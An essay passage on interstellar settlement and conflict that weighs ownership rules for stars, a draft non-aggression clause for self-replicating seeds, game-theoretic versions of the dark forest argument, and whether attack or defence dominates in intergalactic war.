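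The result depends on many generations of independent colonies with varied or changeable values. Hanson (2008) says our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that long-range settlement involves few generations, which leaves less room for selection. But two rivals can race even if neither evolves. In a hypothetical case from a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, two neighbours start expanding at the same time, one wanting to fill its stars with happy lives and the other wanting only to spread as fast as possible. The post's question is how much of the universe would end up as worthwhile lives and how much would be burned for speed.

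The answer depends partly on how much speed the fuel adds. By Korhonen's figures, going a third faster, from 75 to 99 per cent of light speed, takes twelve times the energy. That is worthwhile only if a small lead wins a whole star, as it does in Hanson's model.

A ban on force would not stop this race, because neither side touches the other, and banning harm would stop it only by forbidding nearly all settlement. An ownership rule that makes racing less worthwhile is the better remedy.

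### Who owns an empty star

Under a rule of first arrival, a star belongs to whoever reaches it first. Both parties arrive at the same place, so all observers agree on who came first, and a latecomer can see that the star is taken. Olson assumes this rule because self-replicating machines could fill a galaxy in less time than they take to travel between galaxies, so few galaxies would have two owners. Hanson thinks property rights in empty stars would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling near the speed of light, which is another reason to prefer a rule that needs no advance claims.

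A first-arrival rule rewards racing and leaves late civilizations with little. It also needs a definition of arrival. A legal scholar in Freitas's collection, writing in 1960, required effective possession and continuous occupation of an empty planet, while another proposal relaxed this for distant planets. A single dormant probe owns nothing under the strict version but might own a galaxy under a lenient one.

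Even honest latecomers pose a problem. Suppose a seed travelling at half the speed of light arrives ten years after a rival. News of the rival's landing reaches it less than seven years before its own. Hanson assumes that a seed commits itself to one star and is too weak to try another, so the latecomer would have to settle as a guest or die.

An announced claim would let a civilization reserve a star and travel there at a speed that saves energy. But announcements take little effort, and anyone could claim the whole sky. A deadline for settling would limit this, though it would bring back some of the pressure to race. News of a claim may also arrive too late. If a civilization 200 light years away launches a seed a century after the announcement, it acts in good faith, because the news won't reach it for another hundred years.

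Under relativity, observers moving at different speeds can also disagree about which of two claims came first, if each civilization announced its claim before it could have heard the other's. To settle the order, the claimants would have to agree on a standard of rest. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, considers the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, the most literally universal one.

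Equal shares would remove the advantage of starting early and give a weak civilization less reason to fight for room. But nobody knows how many civilizations there are or will be, and if each gets one share, a civilization could collect more by splitting in two. A civilization may also settle more than its share before it sees the other one. In the earlier example, two civilizations are a billion light years apart and one starts 400 million years early. If they expand at half the speed of light, the early starter first sees the other when its own frontier is 33 million light years short of the midpoint, so it can still stop there. At nine tenths of light speed, its frontier is already 163 million light years past the midpoint, and equal shares would require it to hand over settled galaxies.

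First arrival is the most practical basis for dealing with strangers because it requires no communication. Earth's own colonies can do better by dividing the nearby stars before launch. Either rule should protect home systems. In another passage that Freitas collected, Sylvia Engdahl argued in 1974 that colonists should leave all inhabited solar systems alone, because an intelligent race will someday need all of its own system.

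### Lines that strangers might recognize

Two parties who cannot talk may still respect the same line if each expects the other to notice it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points. In his best-known example, people who must meet in New York without having arranged a time or place do well to try a famous landmark at noon. Wright reports that an American television programme staged this in 2006, and that the players met within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

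In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains how focal points have limited wars. A coastline is a good stopping place because crossing water is an unmistakable step, while crossing any other line is a matter of degree. The taboo on nuclear weapons works similarly, with each side refraining because it expects the other to. Such limits usually need symmetry, since a side that spares enemy cities wants its own spared. Goldstein fears that AIs and humans would lack these shared limits, because AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory.

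Two expanders would at least have stars and spacecraft in common, so the edge of a star system or the gap between galaxies might serve as a boundary, as a coastline does on Earth. But the New York players shared a culture, and Wright stresses how little we can be sure of sharing with aliens. Even units based on physics involve arbitrary choices. Max Planck thought the units he built from constants of nature would hold for "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". Wright used them to pick radio and light frequencies on which aliens might signal, then showed that the frequencies change if one uses the other common version of Planck's constant, which differs by a factor of 2π.

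Searches for alien signals face the same problem with timing. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes proposals to synchronize signals with exploding stars. It notes that pulsars, dead stars that pulse regularly, would give everyone a shared clock but wouldn't single out a moment to signal. *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (2026) uses a pair of bright cosmic bursts to work out when and where to signal, but both sides would still have to guess which pair to use. A wrong guess would only waste the searchers' time, whereas a wrong guess about where a border lies could start a war.

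### A draft clause

*A Proposed Definition of Aggression*, an account of the UN negotiations, records that the delegates readily agreed on a format. After a preamble would come a general definition, a list of acts, a power for the Security Council to add others, and an explanation of when force is lawful. A clause for seeds could adapt it:

1. No seed or colony shall attack first. To attack is to destroy, seize or take control of another party's people, minds or machines, or any part of a system it has settled, by force, message or any other means.
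2. No seed or colony shall threaten a first attack, enter an inhabited system at more than 1 per cent of light speed without consent, settle another civilization's home system, close every route out of it, or launch a self-replicating machine that lacks this rule. If others do these things, that alone does not justify force.
3. A party has settled a system once it has working industry there. The first to do so owns it.
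4. A colony may use force against a party that has attacked anyone, or whose attack is on its way, but only as far as necessary to stop the attack and prevent another. It may dismantle machines that enter its own system and ignore a warning to leave.
5. Each colony judges for itself, and must share its evidence with other colonies. When in doubt, it shall not use force. It may add to the prohibited acts but never to the exceptions.

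The second paragraph restricts what a colony may do without giving it new grounds for war. It also bans launching machines that lack the rule, so a colony can't use them to attack on its behalf, just as the UN barred states from using armed bands that way. The fifth paragraph lets colonies add to the list of forbidden acts, as the Security Council can, but doesn't let them change the grounds for using force.

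The clause still leaves a berserker free until it attacks somebody, and it does nothing about burning resources in a race. Its warnings can also come too late. If a craft leaves from ten light years away at 99 per cent of light speed, a colony sees the launch about 37 days before the craft arrives. Even if the colony sends a warning at once, the craft's reply will arrive only about four hours before the craft does.

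The clause also doesn't provide an impartial judge. Bohlander likewise objects that metalaw names no higher authority to settle disputes. A colony that wants a war can decide that the evidence is convincing, and the war may be over before other colonies have read that evidence.

Aliens will not have read the clause, and nothing in nature would lead them to choose 1 per cent of light speed or "working industry" as criteria. Suppose they accept that a star can be claimed by announcement, and one of Earth's seeds settles an empty star that they reserved long ago. If they remove the settlers as trespassers, the draft clause counts the removal as an attack, and the neighbouring colonies may answer with force, although both sides have kept their own rules.

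## The argument for striking first

A party that pledges never to attack first gives up an option that might one day save it. According to the dark forest argument, no civilization can safely give up that option. If the argument is sound, colonies that follow the draft clause will eventually lose to neighbours that don't, and engineers who want their seeds to survive should leave the clause out.

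The argument takes its name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a wood full of armed hunters who shoot whatever they find. It has five premises:

1. Every civilization puts its own survival above everything else.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the universe's resources are finite.
3. No civilization can find out what another intends.
4. Technology can leap ahead, so a weak civilization may become deadly before anyone can check on it.
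5. A civilization that finds another can destroy it at little risk to itself.

The conclusion is that a civilization should hide, and should destroy any other that it finds.

Liu states the first two premises as axioms and calls the next two the "chain of suspicion" and the "technological explosion". Changkun Ou's 2026 blog post *Dark Forest Theory*, whose proofs he checked by computer, shows that two civilizations can satisfy both axioms, valuing survival and sharing finite resources, and still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, if somebody punishes attackers, or if strikes nearly always fail.

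### Survival, scarcity and suspicion

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, defends the first premise by arguing that an intelligent agent will usually have to survive to achieve its goals, whatever they are. A civilization that expects to outlive its star has more to lose than we do, and might treat a danger a million years away as we treat one a century away. Lane compares this attitude to that of US vice president Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that a 1 per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting help with a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty.

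But striking also puts survival at risk, because a failed strike shows the target who attacked it. Ou calculates that if strikes succeed with probability *q*, a civilization that cares only about survival should strike when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 1 − *q*, plus a small allowance for the other downsides of striking. If strikes work 70 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 30 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of attack, Cheney's threshold, would justify a strike only if strikes worked more than 99 per cent of the time. Valuing survival more highly does not lower the threshold further.

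The argument also depends on whose survival the AI is trying to protect. An attack that destroys one colony does not end a lineage with thousands of them, so a seed that protects the whole lineage has less to fear from any one neighbour than a colony that protects only itself.

Ou's proofs don't depend on the second premise, though competition for resources could make hostility more likely. Korhonen doubts that it would. A civilization that can live aboard starships must already recycle nearly everything, so it would gain little by raiding an inhabited system. Expanders that meet at a border have more to gain, since both want the same galaxies. That gives them a reason to bargain or fight over the border, but it doesn't by itself make extermination worthwhile.

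The third premise is supposed to show how a little suspicion grows into a lot. A peaceful civilization might strike because it fears you, or because it fears that you fear it. Suppose 10 per cent of civilizations are hostile, and each peaceful one strikes with a probability equal to its own estimate of the danger. The danger is then 10 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 90, or 19 per cent. Repeating the sum with 19 per cent gives 27 per cent, and further rounds approach certainty. Ou's post originally drew this conclusion, and he corrected it in September 2026. The calculation works only if some peaceful civilizations would strike even when they thought the danger was very small. If they all wait until the danger passes 30 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of hostility leads none of them to strike, and the danger stays at 10 per cent.

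A civilization's ability to cross interstellar space is some evidence, though weak, about how it treats outsiders. Koberlein (2023), in *Place Your Bets*, summarizes a reply by Steven Firth, who argues that any such civilization must have learned to cooperate and to overcome serious problems at home. But the Europeans who destroyed American civilizations also cooperated among themselves. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, expects any advanced civilization we encounter to consist of machines. If so, the evidence is weaker still, because their makers' evolution may reveal little about the machines' goals.

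### Leaps in technology

Liu's example of a technological explosion is our own, which took about three hundred years. Lane thinks artificial intelligence would make such explosions faster. They would also seem faster to travellers moving near the speed of light, because the travellers' clocks run slow. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, describe a civilization whose ships' clocks run ten thousand times slower than clocks outside, so that five thousand years of a rival's history would pass in six months on board. Such ships are also easy to destroy, so Reiss and Feng think their crews would have a strong motive to behave as the dark forest argument predicts.

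Yet a technological leap is as dangerous to an attacker as to anyone else. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. Korhonen points out that an attacker's picture of its target would be at least 400 years out of date when the attack arrived. The attacker might also have misread what it saw, just as a sixteenth-century captain who saw sails at a modern seaside resort would conclude that his galleon had nothing to fear. An advanced civilization might even build primitive-looking decoys to find out who attacks them.

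The fourth premise also depends on technology having no ceiling within reach. Korhonen assumes there is one, in which case two expanders that have each been growing for hundreds of millions of years have probably both reached it. A colony has more reason to fear a technological leap when it finds a young civilization.

### Risk dominance and the Hobbesian trap

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that two civilizations could go to war without scarcity or hostility. They start from a theory of language in which words get their meaning from use in a shared setting. Two civilizations that only exchange signals have no shared setting, so they can't learn to understand each other. Each may then attack out of fear, although both would prefer peace, which is known as a Hobbesian trap. According to Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, their model is a two-player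 game between the United States and the Soviet Union, and they extend it to first contact by informal argument. War is the "risk-dominant" outcome of that game, but Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis add that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity should strike first.

The risk-dominant outcome of a stag hunt is the one that results if each side treats the other as equally likely to hold or strike. With the payoffs used earlier, striking then averages 2.5 and holding averages 2, so war is risk-dominant.

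In Ou's model, chances of survival can replace invented payoffs. Suppose strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and the target of a failed strike hits back with the same success rate. A civilization that strikes first dies only if its strike fails and the reply succeeds, a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, so it survives 79 per cent of the time. A civilization that does not strike is safe if the other side does not strike either, and survives 30 per cent of the time if the other side does. The table repeats the calculation for strikes that succeed 40 per cent of the time.

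| Chance of survival | Other side holds | Other side strikes | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strikes succeed 70% of the time** | | | |
| Hold | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Strike first | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| **Strikes succeed 40% of the time** | | | |
| Hold | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Strike first | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Striking is risk-dominant when a strike's chance of success is above 50 per cent, and holding is risk-dominant below that. The threshold falls to 45 per cent if a tenth of civilizations would strike regardless. Ou also proves that if both sides' estimates of the success rate contain a small error, both will choose the risk-dominant option, so in this model two peaceful civilizations go to war out of fear only when strikes usually work.

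Firth objects that the trap depends on excessive aversion to risk, and that both sides should consider what they could gain from contact. The averages in the table assume no aversion to risk, but they do omit any benefit from contact, because the first premise counts only survival. At a 70 per cent success rate, holding would be better than striking only if peaceful contact were worth more than 28 points of survival probability. A civilization that valued knowledge or company might value contact that much, but one that valued only survival would not.

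The table overstates the case for striking because it assumes that a successful strike removes the danger from the other side. That is true only if the strike lands before the other side launches its own. If two attacks pass each other on the way, each side survives at most 30 per cent of the time, no better than if it had not attacked. Between civilizations ten light years apart, even a strike near the speed of light can prevent only attacks that the rival would have launched at least ten years later. Striking first may therefore help against a rival that could become dangerous, but not against one that is about to attack.

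### Getting away with it

According to Korhonen, an attacker escapes punishment only if four conditions hold. It must identify everything that could hit back, hit all of it, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third civilization able and willing to attack it in response. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each condition, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, so the chance of punishment is 18.5 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance of punishment is 34 per cent.

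Survivors make the third condition hard to meet. Korhonen says that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year could repopulate Earth to seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would take about 1,400 years at that rate, but this is still a short reprieve for an attacker that wanted lasting safety. The most important witnesses may be related colonies, on either side. Other colonies of the victim's species are likely to be in touch with it, and the attacker's sister colonies would learn that they live beside something willing to exterminate its neighbours.

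Multiplying the four numbers is correct if each is the attacker's confidence in a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If they are separate estimates, multiplying them is correct only if the steps fail independently. They probably don't, since poor intelligence would spoil both the list of targets and the aim. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance of punishment would be only 0.05 if all four failures always occurred together, and 0.20 if no two ever did. At 90 per cent, the range is 0.10 to 0.40. The published figures are therefore close to the worst case for the attacker. They are also based on the assumption that every failure leads to punishment, although Korhonen admits that survivors might prefer to hide.

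To estimate how large a risk would deter an attacker, Korhonen borrows an assumption from nuclear strategy, that the prospect of losing ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the population, so he suggests that an expected loss of between 1 and 10 per cent of everything a civilization has would be enough. A 0.185 chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 18.5 per cent, well above that range. But if an expander risked only one of its thousand systems at the same odds, its expected loss would be about 0.02 per cent, far too little to deter it by this standard.

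The standard also leaves out the danger of waiting. In 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested provoking a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. Advocates of preventive war reasoned that war was inevitable and would be worse later. A 0.185 chance of punishment looks small to someone who believes that. A party that cares only about survival should compare the risk of dying after a strike with the risk of dying without one.

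### Unseen civilizations

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if one civilization turns up near us, there are probably many others that we haven't noticed. Since we are still here, some mechanism may keep civilizations from attacking. If both sides of a first contact reason this way, each will expect the other not to attack, and neither will have a reason to strike. In the example with a 70 per cent success rate, the argument only has to bring each side's estimate of the danger below 30 per cent.

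The argument depends on the mechanism of protection, which remains unspecified. If civilizations survive because they hide well, the protection ends when one of them finds another. Fear of retaliation by witnesses would be a better mechanism. Suppose each unseen civilization has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a strike and destroying the striker. With twenty of them, the striker's chance of survival falls from 79 per cent to 79 × 0.99²⁰, or just under 65 per cent. That is slightly worse than the chance of surviving by holding when the other side is equally likely to strike or hold. Twenty would therefore be enough to make peace the risk-dominant outcome, as long as they punished only strikers.

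A commenter in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the grabby aliens model gives a strong reason to doubt that many civilizations are hiding. If many are, their number can make an attack more likely. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses a case in which many civilizations want a newly discovered planet destroyed, but each would rather another carried out the attack. As the number of civilizations grows, each becomes less likely to attack, but the chance that at least one does approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of attacking and *v* is the value of the planet's destruction to each civilization. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, the planet's chance of escape never rises much above 10 per cent.

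Simulations also give mixed results. In one of two models that Kwan Hong Tan published in September 2026, civilizations enter and leave a galaxy, and each attack makes those nearby more hostile. A dark forest appears under only some conditions. In one of Ou's simulations, a hundred civilizations passed their strategies on to their successors. Strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time, so the theory favoured striking, but striking fell to 2 per cent or less among non-hostile civilizations in all twelve runs. The theory assumes that both sides have found each other, but most victims in the simulation had not yet found their attackers, so killing them removed few threats and exposed the attackers to everyone else.

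### Dam's open roster

Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asks how far any of these answers can be trusted when nobody knows who else is there. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players. In Dam's model, a party can never be certain it has found everyone nearby.

In the model, a party that has located another chooses to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, and tries to survive for as many time steps as possible. Unseen parties may attack the first party, help it, or strike the party it has located. They may also react to its choice, after a delay that depends on their distance.

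The main example is as favourable to striking as possible. The party that has been located is a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first, and each attack kills 99 per cent of the time. A strike against it works 90 per cent of the time, and even a step without an attack carries a 10 per cent chance of dying from other causes. These are the chances of surviving to the start of each of three steps.

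| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

If nobody else acts, striking is better by 0.72 steps. But suppose an unseen party is about to destroy the aggressor anyway, and will then protect our party if it has held its fire or kill it if it has struck. Restraint then yields nearly 2.8 steps and striking about 1.9, so restraint is better by 0.9. If *w* is the probability of this second situation, striking is better overall when 0.72 × (1 − *w*) > 0.9 × *w*, which is true when *w* is below 0.445.

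Dam proves that this is the worst case, and that the same reasoning applies to any choice. Let *m* be the advantage of one course over another when no unseen party acts, *n* the number of steps after the first, and *a* the chance of surviving a quiet step. The first course is better under every belief about what unseen parties would do only if the probability that one of them acts is at most

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

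Since *m* is always smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), the threshold is always below one half. So if a party gives at least even odds that someone unseen will act, there is always some belief about them under which another course is better, unless the party knows that every other course would kill it.

For the known aggressor, the threshold depends on how far ahead the party looks and on whether unseen parties might help it.

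| Steps after the first | Threshold | Threshold if unseen parties never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls to 0.039 because of a strong assumption that a protector could make the party nearly immortal. Over two hundred steps, such protection could add as many as 179 steps of survival. Striking adds only about 7, because other causes will probably kill the party within a few dozen steps anyway. If protection could raise the chance of surviving a step only from 90 to 95 per cent, the threshold would be about 0.30.

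The threshold is higher when unseen parties are farther away, because they take longer to respond. With six later steps, it is 0.398 if an unseen party can respond by the first step and 0.768 if none can respond before the fifth. An isolated colony could therefore rely more on what it knows about its neighbour, but it can't be certain that it is isolated, because it may have missed someone closer.

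Dam also shows that a strike can help for reasons unrelated to its target. Suppose a strong predator and a weak one are both out of sight, each with one attack. The strong one has found our party and plans to attack it. If our party strikes a harmless neighbour, it reveals itself to the weak predator, which attacks at once and usually fails. The strong predator now has a slightly lower chance of finding our party alive, so it uses its attack elsewhere, an effect Dam calls displacement. In Dam's numbers, attacking our party is worth 0.891 to the strong predator if our party has stayed quiet and 0.803 if it has struck, while attacking another target is worth 0.847. Our party survives for an average of 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it doesn't.

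Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint, and the theorem undermines a simple case for peace as much as a simple case for war. Passing the threshold makes the choice depend on what the party thinks unseen strangers would do, but it does not make a course wrong. If the party thinks strangers are as likely to punish restraint as striking, the two possibilities roughly cancel out, and the choice depends on the facts about the neighbour.

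There is some reason to expect strangers to punish a civilization more often for striking than for doing nothing. A strike shows that the attacker is dangerous and can give away its position, while doing nothing reveals less. Chao Yu argued in 2015 that a hunter who shoots a child may bring better hunters after him. Displacement is a possible exception, but it requires two predators with the right strengths and timing. The risk of punishment therefore favours restraint, but only if capable witnesses are likely enough to matter.

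### When a pledge is rational

Unlike silent restraint, a pledge can change what the other side expects. In the earlier example, strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time and a tenth of civilizations are hostile whatever happens. Suppose a peaceful rival strikes only if it doesn't believe the pledge. A party whose pledge always convinces peaceful rivals then survives 93 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent if it strikes first. If the pledge never convinces anyone, the party survives 30 per cent of the time.

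The pledge is therefore the better choice if it convinces at least 78 per cent of peaceful rivals. If strikes succeed only 40 per cent of the time, it needs to convince 45 per cent. With the twenty witnesses from the earlier example and a 70 per cent success rate, it needs to convince 55 per cent. If peaceful rivals would not attack anyway, restraint gives the full 93 per cent, and the pledge's only drawback is losing the option of striking a proven enemy.

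That option can be valuable. In Dam's example, if nobody else acts, a party that knows its neighbour will attack gives up 0.72 steps out of three by waiting as the draft clause requires. A pledge that others believe can also invite attack if the situation resembles the game of chicken, which *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes as a model of preemption and deterrence. In chicken, each side wants to strike if it expects the other to back down, so a party that pledges restraint must still be able to retaliate.

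Announcing a pledge is also risky. Ou finds the case for hiding much stronger than the case for striking, because it assumes only that a few civilizations are hostile and that broadcasting makes the sender easier to find. A small colony that cares only about survival should therefore keep its pledge secret until the other side has found it. An expander whose territory is already visible reveals much less by announcing its pledge.

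A civilization that values only survival has the least reason to keep a pledge when the other side is weak but growing. In Ou's second simulation, civilizations grew, learned from observation and made their own decisions. Non-hostile ones struck 68 per cent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. They did so even when no civilization was hostile, because they lost almost nothing by striking small ones. Typically, 36 per cent of discoveries ended in a strike. That share fell to 1 per cent when the loss from a strike was 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, instead of 0.05 per cent, and to 14 per cent when 60 per cent of onlookers could trace a strike to its source. A seed that can destroy a young civilization unseen and with little loss to itself has no reason to spare it unless its makers gave it some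 goal besides survival.

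## Whether attack or defence has the advantage across space

If attacking is rarely worthwhile, a colony gives up little by pledging never to attack first. The pledge is also easier to believe, because rivals who can see that the colony would lose by attacking do not have to trust it. Both points hold only if conditions are defence-dominant, meaning that whoever holds a star or a galaxy can keep it with far fewer resources than anyone else would need to take it.

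In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that war between galaxies fits this description, and Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours. In Millidge's scenario, one civilization holds the Milky Way and another holds Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each uses the energy of its entire galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent. The attacker can use lasers, projectiles or invasion fleets, and nothing travels faster than light.

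### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Wiblin puts the combined power of one galaxy's lasers at 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is too short.)

That assumes all the light lands on the planet. A laser beam spreads as it travels, though a wider source makes it spread less. *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (2025) gives a formula for the radius of the spot, which for a perfect beam is

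2λ*d* / (π*D*),

where λ is the wavelength, *d* the distance and *D* the width of the laser array. With infrared light of about one micrometre, an array in Andromeda one kilometre wide would light up a spot here with a radius of 107 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun). That is more than three times as far out as Neptune. A spot the size of Earth needs an array 2.5 million kilometres wide, nearly twice the width of the Sun. Real arrays do worse than the formula, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 if they are dense and 5 to 8 if they are sparse.

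Millidge's analysis assumes arrays thousands of kilometres wide and spots a few hundred kilometres in radius, but these figures are inconsistent. An array 5,000 kilometres wide gives a spot with a radius of 3.2 million kilometres, so only about four millionths of the light would hit Earth. A spot with a radius of 300 kilometres would need an array 53 million kilometres wide.

The conclusion about planets holds anyway, because an attacker can kill everything on a planet without vaporizing it. With a 5,000-kilometre array, the power of a single Sun-like star would still light Earth almost 9,000 times as brightly as the Sun does.

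Aiming is harder because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If the attacker's estimate of a star's sideways speed is wrong by one centimetre per second, the beam misses by about 10 AU. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025), which considers lasers as signals, also stresses the need to point precisely and know in detail how stars move. An attacker could make up for poor aim by widening the beam and using more stars. A thousand Sun-like stars could light a circle 10 AU in radius at more than 30 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth.

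This doesn't work against something that moves at random. A habitat able to change its speed by 100 metres per second, less than half the speed of an airliner, could be anywhere within 1.7 light years of its expected position after five million years. Spread over a circle of that radius, the full 10³⁵ watts would be about a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth. Reiss and Feng similarly advise that ships travelling near the speed of light follow an unpredictable path to reduce the danger.

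Others are also more likely to see a wide beam, because nearly all its light continues past the target. Lubin (2016) found in *The Search for Directed Intelligence* that similar laser systems would be detectable at vast distances, but only by observers in the beam's path.

### Projectiles and fleets

A projectile can look for its target on the way and steer towards it, so it can hit a moving target. But light from the launch reaches the defenders before the projectile does. If they see a launch *d* light years away, and the projectile travels at a share *v* of light speed, they have *d*(1/*v* − 1) years before it arrives. A launch from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed gives defenders 278,000 years, which Wiblin rounds down to 250,000. At 99 per cent, they have 25,000 years.

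Defenders who miss the launch have much less time. Suppose a projectile is travelling at 90 per cent of light speed, and they first spot it by light that left it 1,000 light years away. When that light arrives, the projectile is only 100 light years away. If they fire a laser at once, the beam meets it 53 light years out, 58 years before impact.

An attacker can make its projectiles cold and dark, but hiding them completely would be difficult. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) describes how a craft near light speed scatters the microwave background and collides with gas much as particles collide in an accelerator. In *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed*, Garner, Lakhtakia and colleagues (2017) found that a fast craft's radar echo is many orders of magnitude stronger when it approaches than when it recedes. Defenders could also scatter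 dust along the likely routes. A projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would hit a milligram of dust with the energy of 28 tons of TNT. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that above a certain speed no shield held together by molecular bonds could withstand such grains.

Wiblin's main argument for the defence is that a projectile takes a lot of energy to launch and little to deflect. How little depends on the size of the array the defenders use to direct light at it. A 1,000-kilogram projectile at 90 per cent of light speed carries the energy of 28 gigatons of TNT. Half a light year from a planet, a sideways push of less than 40 centimetres per second would make it miss. If all the defenders' light hit the projectile, this push would take about two billionths of the projectile's energy. But at that range the beam from a 1,000-kilometre array is 3.2 kilometres in radius, and nearly all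 of it misses a target one metre wide. The push then takes about 9 per cent of the projectile's energy. With a 10-kilometre array, it takes nearly 900 times the projectile's energy.

Deflecting a projectile with a laser takes fewer resources as the projectile gets closer, but defenders have less time for a second shot. Boiling material off the projectile's surface would also push it harder than light alone. But a projectile with working sensors and thrusters could steer back on course, so defenders have to damage those too. Defenders who built large lasers in advance therefore have the advantage.

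Invasion fleets are the weakest of the three weapons because they have to stop. Their exhaust points at the defenders while they brake, which Wiblin says would take thousands of years. He also says that the means of stopping roughly double the load, but a rocket needs much more than that. To stop from 90 per cent of light speed with exhaust leaving at half the speed of light, it needs 18 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrives. The ships that survive then face an enemy with all its industry nearby. A fleet is therefore useful only after other weapons have wrecked the defences, unless a few replicators can arrive unnoticed.

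### Dispersed defence

Millidge recommends that defenders stop living around planets and stars. They would extract the hydrogen from their stars and share it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years and an orbit that changes at random. Sensors and lasers would surround the galaxy, with spare industry and weapons for retaliation hidden inside it. Wiblin quotes Millidge comparing an attack on such a civilization to "trying to punch holes in a fog".

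The hidden weapons would not have to be ready for immediate use. Korhonen points out that keeping nuclear forces on alert risks accidents, and that this risk largely disappears when any attack takes decades or centuries to arrive. A colony under a non-aggression rule could spend years establishing who had attacked it before it retaliated.

One of Wiblin's readers objected that an attacker with more industry could send more projectiles than the defences could handle. Suppose the defences stop 9,999 out of every 10,000 projectiles. If the attacker sends 10,000, the chance of stopping them all is 37 per cent. A civilization confined to one planet would probably die, while a dispersed one would typically lose a habitat or two out of billions. The attacker would have to overwhelm defences almost everywhere to destroy the dispersed civilization.

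Dense structures are easy targets, but they have advantages over dispersed ones. Collectors packed around a star use its energy more efficiently than scattered habitats do, and a dense computer can run faster than one whose parts are light years apart. A civilization that mainly wants what only dense structures can provide would give up much of what it is defending if it dispersed.

### Whether conquest pays

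Carl Shulman, who writes the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, was less confident when the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether attack or defence would have the advantage in space. A star releases its energy over billions of years. If an attack uses a thousand years of a star's output and the winner then holds the target star for a billion years, the winner gains a million times the energy the attack used, so even a very wasteful attack could be worthwhile. But if defenders could burn the star's fuel quickly, or turn the star into a black hole and extract the energy, they could defend it with the energy the attacker wanted. Shulman said he did not know how these effects would balance out.

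Both arguments depend on how hard hydrogen fusion is outside a star. Shulman notes that it is extremely hard, yet Millidge's habitats rely on it. If it is easy, defenders can leave their stars and can also burn the resources an attacker wants before the attacker takes them. If it isn't, defenders have to stay near stars that an attacker can find and would want to own.

Even with a large defensive advantage, a colony needs time to build enough defences to make conquest unprofitable. Suppose an attacker has to spend 100 times as much as the defender. Conquest stops being profitable once the defender has put 1 per cent of the star's value into defence, which for a star with a billion years left is ten million years of output. A colony that has held the star for a century can have spent at most a hundred years of output, so an attacker would need to spend at most ten thousand years of output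 to gain a star worth 100,000 times that.

A neighbour with a single star could not raise that much quickly, but an expander with a thousand stars could do so in ten years. The colony's best protection is that undefended stars are easier targets, as Ćirković pointed out, and this lasts only while undefended stars remain.

Unequal technology makes the problem worse, and a rival could have a very long head start. Korhonen cites an estimate that the median rocky planet in our galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If both sides have reached the technological ceiling that Korhonen assumes, the older civilization has more territory but no better weapons. Another reader of Wiblin's presentation thought it naive to expect such civilizations to fight with ships, lasers and bullets. Unknown weapons could help either side, which makes any confident prediction doubtful.

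Defence-dominance also doesn't rule out attacks by those who don't want to own what they attack, since an attacker that values destruction for its own sake can accept a loss. Wiblin thinks even this attacker would often do better to negotiate, partly because others might see the war and intervene.

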